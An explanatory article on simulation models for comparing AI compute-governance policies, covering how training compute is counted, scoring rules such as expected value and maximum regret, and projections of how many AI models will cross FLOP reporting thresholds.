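# Simulation models for comparing AI compute-governance options against numeric targets

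## What does it mean to simulate a compute-governance policy?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. A government might require developers to report very large training runs, stop a rival country from buying advanced chips, or agree with other governments on a shared limit on compute. Governments can't test two such policies over the same decade and compare the results, so researchers build computer models. A model takes a policy and a set of assumptions and calculates numbers such as the share of the world's AI chips that a country could hide from inspectors. If the analyst sets a target beforehand, meaning the number that would count as success, the model can show how often each policy meets it.

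### Counting compute

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation it does for a task, such as training a model, and policies act on both. The amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this amount to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is then its speed. Reporting rules usually specify an amount of calculation, while export rules apply to the chips themselves. Because chips vary, modellers often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing power.

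A developer can estimate its training compute in two ways, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain the EU's AI Act to the companies it binds, accept either. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the fraction of that peak they actually reach. The other starts from the model's design. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, a good approximation is

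C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training run. The European Commission works through real cases in an annex. A model with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion training tokens comes to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the second formula. Another developer spent 370,000 chip-hours on H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and at 50% utilisation that gives 6.5 × 10²³. Turn the first formula round, keep the same assumptions, and 10²⁵ FLOP, the line at which the AI Act's heavier duties begin, is about 5.6 million H100-hours, or some 2,600 chips busy for 90 days.

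All of these figures are approximate. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, prefers counting operations because the hardware method requires guessing U. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

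Deciding which compute to count is a bigger problem. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The Commission wants the cumulative total for the largest models. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count, and neither does the compute that went into a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists this imitation, known as distillation, among the uses of compute that improve a model but are left out of the usual counts. Two simulations with different counting rules could therefore produce different lists of models that cross a threshold, even from the same facts.

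### Why governments can act on it

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have much less control over those. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable: a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and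 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These ratings are judgements, but the gap seems hard to dispute.

How far these properties hold is disputed. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could bury a data centre or hide it inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that existing policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. A modeller can easily repeat this mistake by writing "inspectors count the chips" into the equations, which assumes that inspectors can count them.

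Better algorithms also make compute rules less effective over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²³ in three years, and a threshold fixed at today's level would miss it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that as long as scaling keeps paying off, the few developers who spend the most on compute will still build the most capable models, and compute rules can reach those developers. This argument works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from an absolute level of ability, which takes less compute to reach every year. Some specialised systems have never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which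 predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

### The policy options

A **reporting threshold** places duties on providers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as a systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts compute as a stand-in for capability until a better measure matures.

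**Export controls** forbid the sale of advanced chips to particular countries or require a license for it. According to Heim and colleagues, the US controls on sales to China aim to make it harder for Chinese developers to build frontier models, which take thousands of chips working together.

With **tradable permits**, a government would cap the total compute that developers may use, issue permits for that amount and let developers trade them, much as carbon markets do with emissions.

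A **cap on training** prohibits runs above a certain size, perhaps with exceptions for developers that can show strong evidence of safety.

**Verified international limits** bind several countries to such a cap and add inspections, because each will suspect the others of running a covert project. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP and starts monitoring at 10²². This ceiling is strict, since a run at that level would cost about a million dollars and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much compute.

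### The parts of a simulation

These options look too different to compare, but a framework called XLRM, used in another field, can help. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND, an American policy research institute, asked how the world could keep both economic growth and a healthy environment through the century. The question involved "deep uncertainty", meaning that the parties can't agree on how the system works or how likely its possible futures are. RAND sorted the parts of its analysis into four categories. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that decision-makers don't control; L for the policy levers they do control; R for the relationships that connect the two to outcomes, which the modeller writes as equations or code; and M for the metrics by which people judge the outcomes. In the RAND study, a growth rate was an X, a policy to make growth less polluting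 was an L, and longevity was an M.

Compute policies fit the same slots:

| Slot | Reporting threshold | Chip export rule | Verified international limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: external uncertainties | Yearly growth of training compute | The rival's own chip production | Chips already hidden when the agreement starts |
| L: levers | The FLOP level, and whether it rises over time | Which chips need a licence | The size of the cap and the number of inspectors |
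| R: relationships | How training runs grow from year to year | Chips bought, made, smuggled and worn out add up to a stock | Larger hidden sites are easier to find |
| M: metrics | Number of models covered | The rival's share of world compute | Years until inspectors find a covert project |

In a toy simulation, suppose a government wants its reporting rule to exempt smaller developers for at least three years. The lever is a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The metric is the time until a developer whose largest run today takes 10²⁴ FLOP has to report, and the target is at least three years. The relationship is compound growth. If the developer's largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP after t years, so the developer reaches the threshold when t = 2 / log₁₀(g).

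The remaining external uncertainty is g, the yearly growth factor, and published figures for it differ. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives growth of four to five times a year for notable and frontier models between 2010 and May 2024. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, gives roughly ten times a year for frontier models. The first paper's range alone is wide enough to change whether the policy meets its target. At fourfold growth the developer has 3.3 years and the policy meets the target, but at fivefold growth the developer has 2.9 years and the policy just misses. At tenfold growth the developer has 2 years.

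A modeller can handle that sort of doubt by running the model thousands of times with g drawn at random from a plausible range, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. This doesn't resolve doubt about which slot a quantity belongs in. The toy model treats growth as outside the developer's control, but a real firm might hold its runs just under 10²⁶ to avoid the paperwork. Growth would then depend on the lever and belong among the relationships. RAND warned about this "structural uncertainty", or doubt about which links belong in a model. The right slot also depends on who is deciding. World chip production is an outside factor for a government setting a domestic threshold, but partly a lever for an alliance that controls the lithography machines.

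### Forecasts, simulations and written scenarios

The same developer can appear in three sorts of statement about the future. "There is a 70% chance that it passes 10²⁶ FLOP within three years" is a forecast, a claim about what will happen, and events will count for or against it. "If its runs grow fourfold a year, it passes 10²⁶ FLOP in 3.3 years" is the output of a simulation, and it holds whenever the assumptions do, whether or not anyone believes them. A written scenario tells one sequence of events: the developer splits its run between two subsidiaries, an engineer leaks the plan, and the regulator rewrites the rule in a hurry. It usually carries no probability, and it can include a leak, for which the toy model has no variable. (RAND uses "scenario" more narrowly, for one strategy played out in one future, which is closer to a single run of a model.)

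*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents a method that uses computation to improve decisions rather than predictions. Lempert borrows a distinction between consolidative and exploratory models. A consolidative model combines all the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. An exploratory model maps many sets of assumptions to their consequences without favouring any one set. Models of compute policy mostly have to be exploratory, because nobody can validate a model of a treaty that hasn't been signed. Their conclusions are therefore weaker. RAND concedes that its methods can't prove one strategy better than another in every possible future and can only support a case with a large, well-chosen sample of futures.

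*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and likewise locates its value in exposing unintended consequences. *GPS-Bench* criticizes researchers for rarely scoring policy simulations against what actually happened. Modelers can fairly defend an assumed growth rate by saying it was never a prediction, but that is a poor defense of the relationships in a model. A line of code that turns an export ban into a certain amount of smuggling is a claim about how the world works, and it can be checked against the record where governments have already tried such bans.

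### The families of models

Researchers have built several kinds of model for these questions, each suited to part of the problem:

- Projections extend past trends in training compute and count how many AI models would pass a given threshold.
- Supply accounts add up the chips that each country makes, buys, smuggles and retires.
- Detection models estimate how likely inspectors and intelligence services are to find a covert project, and how soon.
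- System dynamics models step stocks, flows and feedback loops through time, so that a policy's effects can build on themselves.
- Agent-based models simulate separate actors, such as firms and regulators, that follow decision rules and react to one another.
- Economic race models work out how much safety competing developers or states would give up for speed.

No single model seems to score all the policy options against one set of targets. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, though it may have missed some. The closest work addresses other problems. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) compares many AI policies in one framework, but the harms it simulates are political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media. *GPS-Bench* tests whether a system can predict which laws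 pass, whom they affect and in which direction. Neither has a variable for chips. Comparing an export rule with a training cap therefore requires separate models, one of which might report a rival's share of world compute and the other the number of AI models above a threshold.

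## How is a policy scored against a numeric target?

To compare an export rule with a training cap, an analyst needs a metric that both policies affect, a target for that metric, and a method for ranking the policies from thousands of simulation runs. All three are human choices, and any of them can change which policy ranks first.

### The metrics and their units

Models of compute policy report roughly eight kinds of number:

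| Metric | Unit | What it measures or stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Number of AI models above a threshold, by year | Stands in for how much risky development regulators can see, and for the paperwork they cause |
| Compute ratio | One country's compute as a percentage of another's | Stands in for the gap in AI capability, and so for military or economic advantage |
| Hidden share | Percentage of the world's AI chips, in H100-equivalents, that inspectors don't know about | Stands in for what a covert project could build |
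| Detection | Probability of finding a covert project by a given date, or years until discovery | Stands in for deterrence, and for the head start a cheat would get |
| Delay | Years by which a policy postpones a given capability | Stands in for the safety work that people could do in the meantime |
| Catastrophe | Probability over a stated period | An outcome people care about |
| Cost | Dollars per year, including lost output | An outcome people care about |
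| Market concentration | Herfindahl–Hirschman index, from near 0 to 10,000 | Stands in for high prices and private power |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent, so a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000.

Catastrophe and cost are the only rows that nearly everyone cares about for their own sake. (Market concentration might be a third for someone who thinks private power over AI is bad regardless of prices.) The rest are proxies, which matter only as far as they are linked to an outcome people care about. A two-year delay, for example, does no good if nobody uses the time. Unfortunately, modellers can calculate the proxies best. They can work out a chip count from records of factory output and sales. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so an estimate of its probability mostly reflects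 the modeller's assumptions about how capability leads to catastrophe.

A policy's score can depend heavily on how the target is defined. A covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 10 million has a hidden share of 1%. If the world's stock doubles, that share halves, even though the project has as many chips as before. The ratio of a rival's compute to the leader's also fails to track absolute amounts. If the leader's stock quadruples and the rival stays at 10% of it, the rival's compute has quadrupled too. A ratio is suitable when the concern is military advantage, and an absolute count is suitable when the concern is what a hidden cluster could train.

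Time to detection is hard to average because in some runs inspectors never find the project. Averaging only the other runs would make the inspectors look better than they are. It's safer to report the chance of discovery by a fixed date, or a median that counts the failures as "never". Delay has to be measured against a baseline, so the modeller runs the same future twice, with and without the policy, and subtracts the dates.

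### Four scoring rules

For a metric where lower is better, such as a rival's compute as a percentage of the leader's, x(j, f) is the result of policy j in future f, p(f) is the probability of that future, and T is the target.

The **expected result** is the average over all futures, weighted by probability:

E(j) = Σ p(f) · x(j, f)

The **probability of meeting the target** adds up the probabilities of the futures in which the policy succeeds:

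S(j) = Σ p(f), over the futures where x(j, f) ≤ T

In a Monte Carlo simulation this is just the fraction of runs that meet the target.

**Maximum regret** starts from the gap between the policy and the best available policy in the same future, and takes the largest gap:

R(j, f) = x(j, f) − min x(k, f), over all policies k

Rmax(j) = max R(j, f), over all futures f

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND study that used the XLRM scheme, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) take this idea from the statistician L. J. Savage. Their version has the opposite signs because they score performance, where higher is better.

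The **weighted sum** combines several metrics m₁, m₂ and so on, with weights that express how much each one matters:

W(j) = w₁ · m₁(j) + w₂ · m₂(j) + …

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break scoring rules into three steps: convert each raw result or leave it unchanged, choose which futures to keep, and combine the remaining results. The expected result is the average of the raw results over every future. The probability of meeting the target is calculated by converting each result to a pass or a fail before averaging. Maximum regret is calculated by converting each result to its distance from the best policy and keeping only the future where that distance is largest. A weighted sum doesn't fit this pattern because it combines metrics, not futures, so an analyst first has to reduce each metric to a single figure using one of the other rules.

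### An example in which the rules disagree

In an invented example, a government wants a rival to have at most 10% of the leader's compute. It can choose between two policies and faces four equally likely futures.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Mean | Meets 10% target | Maximum regret | Meets 12% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4% | 6% | 8% | 30% | 12% | 3 of 4 | 19 points | 3 of 4 |
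| Policy B | 9% | 9% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 2 of 4 | 5 points | 4 of 4 |

Policy A meets the target in three of the four futures and policy B in two, so A has the better chance of success, 75% against 50%. B has the better mean and the smaller maximum regret, because it trails A by 5, 3 and 3 points in the first three futures but leads by 19 points in the fourth.

If the target is raised to 12%, B succeeds in all four futures and A still succeeds in three, so B now does better on every measure, although neither the policies nor the futures have changed. A has the better chance of success at any target from 4% to just under 11%, and B has the better chance at any target from 11% to just under 30%. If the government picked 10% because it was a round number, its choice of policy may depend only on that rounding.

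This happens because pass-or-fail scoring treats B's misses by one point the same as A's miss by twenty. McPhail and colleagues recommend that kind of scoring for real constraints, such as a city's water supply having to meet demand. Some compute rules do have a real threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, but a rival's power doesn't jump when its compute passes 10% of the leader's. McPhail and colleagues also associate a demanding threshold with strong risk aversion, though they call that rating subjective. In the A and B case, a demanding target has the opposite effect. At 10%, B gets no credit for missing narrowly, so the analyst chooses A despite its disastrous miss.

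The ranking by mean depends on the probabilities assigned to the futures. If the first three futures remain equally likely, A has the better mean once the chance of the fourth falls below about 16%. For any analysis that relies on probabilities, Lempert and colleagues recommend calculating how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Maximum regret ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million future can decide the ranking. Lempert and colleagues also give a relative version, which divides regret by the best result in that future, on the grounds that $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made a million. By that measure A's worst regret is 173% (19/11) and B's is 125% (5/4), so B still wins, but by much less.

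McPhail and colleagues point out that if one policy does better than the other in every future, the ranking is the same whichever rule the analyst picks, so it's worth checking for that first.

Climate economists have found the same disagreement with real models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 climate-economy models from published parts, found the best emissions policy under each, and tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net CO₂ emissions by 2050. Maximising average welfare, with the models treated as equally likely, gives a policy that reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. As with policy A, erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times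 as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

The scoring rule may not explain the whole thirty-year gap, though. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the smallest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. That is odd under the plain definition of regret. The best achievable result in a given future is the same whichever policy is being scored, so the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the best average result. (In the example above, B leads A by 2 points on both.) Part of the gap is presumably due to the absence of the welfare-maximising policy from the 100 candidates, or to the scale on which they measured regret.

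### Adding up several metrics

Suppose B also costs $4 billion a year more than A. B's mean compute ratio is 2 points lower, so B ranks first in a weighted sum only if the weights make one point worth more than $2 billion a year. Every weighted sum contains exchange rates like this, and readers can debate them more easily in dollars per point than as decimal weights.

Barnett and colleagues, whose simulation covers media harms and not chips, show how much the weights can matter. They score a package of measures as

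F = α · M − β · C + γ · D

where M is the reduction in perceived harm, C is cost and D is how much members of the public want the measures. They first rescale the components to a common average and spread, so that no component dominates merely because of its units. With equal weights, the search settles on packages of about one measure. With all the weight on harm, the packages contain about eleven measures on average, and often include some that the experts had ruled out as legally or technically impossible. Barnett and colleagues recommend striking out such measures beforehand, which seems right, since no amount of popularity makes an impossible measure possible.

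The equation also favours short packages, whatever the weights. Each extra measure adds to C, but D is an average, so it doesn't rise just because a package contains more measures that people want. Barnett and colleagues chose an average to avoid rewarding packages that include everything. The choice is reasonable, but a reader who looked only at the three weights would miss this effect.

Analysts can also keep the metrics separate, present the Pareto frontier (the policies that can't be improved on one metric without getting worse on another), and let decision-makers choose. Barnett and colleagues prefer to fix the weights in advance because that forces people to state their priorities openly. *How robust is a robust policy*, which compares five scoring rules on a European energy policy, argues for reporting some measures separately, in particular the average result and the spread around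 it. A minister would probably want to know whether a policy usually does well but occasionally does terribly, or is consistently mediocre, before seeing any combined score.

### Searching for policies that hold up

Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, handles these disagreements by relying less on the scores, which it uses to find out where policies fail. The analyst assembles hundreds to millions of futures, as varied as possible, and includes doubtful ones because omitting a future that turns out to matter is worse than including an impossible one. The computer runs the policies in these futures, and the analyst looks for a policy whose regret stays small across a wide range of them. Its regret should also stay small under several ways of valuing the results, since the parties to a decision may want different things. The computer then searches for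 futures in which that policy fails. If it finds some, people revise the policy and repeat the process. The result is a policy that performs acceptably in many futures and a description of the futures in which it doesn't.

"Acceptably" is close to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets a set standard instead of the best one. A numeric target can supply that standard. Robust decision making adds a list of the futures in which a policy fails, and a technique called scenario discovery can help describe what those futures have in common.

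For A and B, that means finding out what distinguishes the fourth future from the others. Suppose it's the only one in which the rival learns to make its own advanced chips. The government could start with A and switch to B's measures when the rival's chip output passes some trigger. If the switch comes in time, the results are 4, 6, 8 and 11%, which match the better policy in every future. If it comes late and the rival reaches 18%, the mean is 9%, still better than B's, but the maximum regret is 7 points, compared with 5 for B. The government would therefore want to know how quickly it could spot a new chip factory, a question it would not have thought to ask from the original scores alone.

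RAND calls policies like this adaptive. In its study of sustainable growth, no fixed strategy was robust, and the team settled on an adaptive one named Safety Valve and reported the worst futures it could find for that strategy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives similar advice. Drawing on climate policy, financial regulation and public health, it argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty and should act early, with rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has yet shown with a simulation how much an adaptive compute policy would help.

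Robust decision making still requires a lot of judgement, because someone has to decide how much regret counts as small and which futures to include. If the rival fails to make its own chips in nine-tenths of the futures, a policy can succeed in "most futures" for that reason alone. The sample then works as a set of probabilities, even if everyone involved has declined to state any.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge three faults in minimising maximum regret. An unlikely but extreme future can produce clearly unreasonable results, one person's view can count as much as a view held by thousands, and participants can steer the outcome by lying about how seriously they take a future. To address these faults, they propose having the group work through the futures together and publishing where the chosen policy fails. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*,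 still relies on this approach, using several models instead of one and having experts, decision-makers and the public develop the solutions together.

They also concede that robustness doesn't suit everyone, since it appeals to people who worry more about large losses than about missing a large gain. A government that expected to lose an AI race anyway might prefer a policy with a small chance of winning, and being told that the policy is "not robust" wouldn't give it a reason to choose differently.

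### Policies tuned to a proxy

The harder a computer searches for policies that score well on a proxy, the more likely it is to find some that improve the proxy and nothing else. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

If a simulation counts chips by the country where they are located, the export rule with the best compute ratio could be one that drives the rival's developers to rent chips abroad. Their country's measured share would fall, but they would train the same AI models as before. Similarly, raiding every warehouse would find every covert project kept in one, so a policy search that rewards only detection would favor doing so unless the score also counts false alarms or inspectors' hours. Scoring a reporting threshold only by how many AI models it covers would favor a threshold of zero.

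The harm score used by Barnett and colleagues has this problem. A language model writes short stories about a harm five years from now, then rewrites them as if a package of measures were in force. Another language model rates the severity and scale of the harm in both versions, and the study counts the difference as the package's benefit. On test stories, the model's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with those of human raters, so the score is a fair guide to how alarming people find a story. But a package can make a story much less alarming without making the world any safer, and the search cannot distinguish this from a real reduction in harm. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and they offer the results as a guide to which policies deserve a proper evaluation.

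To avoid favoring a policy that improves only the target metric, an analyst can tune policies on one metric and then judge them on others not used in the search, preferably including an outcome such as cost. RAND partly does this by using several value measures. It also helps to include the link from proxy to outcome in the model, even crudely. An assumption such as "halving the rival's compute delays its best model by a year" may well be wrong, but critics can challenge it, which they can't do if the model stops at the compute ratio and leaves readers to guess the effect on the outcome.

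### Scoring the text of a policy

A quicker way to put numbers on policies is to score their text. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rates how strongly an AI bill relates to each of five concerns: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each concern has a rubric of weighted topics. In the industrial policy rubric, for example, workforce development counts for 25% and "infrastructure and compute capacity" for 15%. The team calibrated the tool on 91 policies it had picked as good examples of their kind, with advice from 24 experts, and then tried it on 883 American governance documents.

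The scores resemble a weighted sum and share its weakness of depending on the chosen weights. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the interviews mostly tested whether the topics and their order made sense. One expert worried that a rubric with many items might encourage over-intervention, because a bill can score higher by covering more of them.

The bigger difference from simulation is that Carvão and colleagues measure a policy's emphasis, and they say repeatedly that their tool doesn't assess whether the policy works. A legislator with hundreds of bills can use it to find those concerned with export controls in an afternoon, whereas a simulation needs a modeller to translate each bill into model inputs first. But several of the experts warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement over many years, and little of that appears in its wording.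 A ban on chip exports would get the same rubric score whether a thousand customs officers enforced it or none did, while in a simulation of smuggling the number of officers would be one of the inputs.

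## How many AI models would a compute threshold cover?

A reporting threshold is the easiest compute policy to quantify. The metric is the number of AI models covered, the lever is the threshold itself, and the target could be the most models that a regulator has the staff to evaluate. Under the EU's AI Act, basic rules for general-purpose models start at 10²³ FLOP and heavier duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the technology news site The Stack, at least 201 AI models had passed the lower threshold by July 2025, and another 126 may have. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP.

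### From total compute to a count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project how many AI models will pass such thresholds by the end of 2028. They start from the world's supply of compute rather than from dollars of investment, and they work in five steps:

1. Project the compute that AI work of all kinds will use each year. Training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast attached to the written scenario *AI 2027* has AI compute growing 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning give the forecast three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
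2. Set aside a share for training AI models that developers release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in 2027 and 2028. Running AI models and doing experiments take up the rest.
3. Give the year's largest run between 5% and 50% of the training compute, drawn at random, with a middle value of about 16%.
4. Spread the training compute over runs of different sizes. In past years, the fraction that went to runs of size m or smaller was close to mᵏ, where m is size as a fraction of the largest run and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, runs within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and runs in the next tenfold band down get 9%.
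5. Draw AI models at random in each band until its compute runs out, and count those above each threshold.

In 2023, for example, the training runs in the data used about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵. Runs within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by 1.6 × 10²⁵, the approximate size of a typical run in that range, gives an estimate of about eight runs, compared with the actual count of 11.

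Kumar and Manning ran the projection 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of AI models released by each date, with the range that holds the middle 90% of runs in brackets:

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

### What the count depends on

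The share given to the largest run has a surprisingly strong effect. Call this share s and the year's training compute T. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest get about 0.9T, and a typical one takes about 0.32sT, so their number is roughly

0.9T / 0.32sT ≈ 2.8 / s

The top band contains five or six AI models if the largest run takes half of the training compute, and 56 if it takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to compete at the largest scale, so they make small shares for the largest run more likely for 2025 to 2028 than for earlier years. Without that adjustment, the median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 falls from 165 to 137.

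Giving the two growth rates equal weight raises the median to 195. A bigger problem is that the data come from a database of notable AI models, which includes a model only if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Small AI models often meet none of these criteria, and by 2028 a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will count as small. As a possible correction, Kumar and Manning try values of k from 0.5 to 0.7, which move compute towards smaller runs. This raises the median to 359 and the range to 205–637. The headline range of 103 to 306 is therefore best read as the uncertainty about notable AI models only.

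The share of compute that goes to training is also uncertain. *AI 2027* forecasts that it will fall to 20% by the end of 2027, while an economic model from Epoch AI puts it at 70% in 2028. Kumar and Manning tested the higher shares, but their published results are identical to those for a different test (k between 0.7 and 0.9), so at least one set is presumably a copying mistake.

### Checking the projection

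Kumar and Manning also ran their projection for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. This is weak evidence, because they had fitted the projection to data from those years. A somewhat better test is 2024, because they used that year's data only to set the size of the largest training run. The projection gives 23 AI models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2024, and the recorded count was 24.

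A list from Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from about the middle of 2025, has 33 AI models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The count is uncertain, however, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It also names another 22 AI models that it believes are under the threshold but can't rule out.

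Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a separate projection that starts from investment. It estimates the size of the largest training run by multiplying spending on the largest cluster by computing power per dollar and by the length of the run, then draws the sizes of other runs from their historical distribution. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and 235 AI models exceed 10²⁶ by then. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion because progress disappoints, and 61 models exceed the threshold. In the aggressive scenario, spending reaches $1 trillion, and 528 models do. Epoch AI lowered that spending figure from $2 trillion after finding that the training runs would need more electricity than even a high forecast for all AI.

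Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and about 80 a year later. Kumar and Manning's figures are 24 and 47. Epoch AI's back-test is more convincing than theirs because it predicted a later year using only data up to a cutoff. Its predictions for 2024 missed by an average of five AI models at each of four thresholds with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. However, both projections use the same database, so they could easily share an error.

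A 2025 study that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives a much less certain forecast. Across three dates up to August 2026, its ranges for the number of AI models above 10²⁵ run from 25 to 2,007. The study shares its main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, with the 2024 paper on thresholds as a first filter.

A proper check for 2026 is hard because developers publish so little. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, so either growth has slowed or nobody outside the companies knows how large the newest runs are.

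### Fixed and relative thresholds

Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year. After two years it is 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP starts at a fifth of the largest run and ends at 1/125 of it. A relative threshold set at one tenth of the largest run rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the same two years.

Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold at one tenth would cover a median of 14 to 16 new AI models in each year from 2025 to 2028. The median total above 10²⁵ rises by 48 in 2028 alone, so a threshold there would cover about 48 new models that year, compared with about 15 under the relative threshold. The figure of 165 models above 10²⁵ is a running total, so comparing it with the annual counts would be misleading.

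The relative count also stays steady largely because of how it is calculated. T cancels out of the formula above, so the number of AI models near the largest run doesn't depend on how much compute there is, and Kumar and Manning draw s and k from the same ranges every year. The historical counts varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 for 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI assumes this number instead of deriving it, using 3, 11 or 56 for 2030 depending on the scenario.

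Relative thresholds have practical problems too. *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that developers would find it hard to plan around a moving threshold, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it. Kumar and Manning's version reduces the planning problem by fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest AI model at the start of each period. The Joint Research Centre's experts would rather raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced AI models.

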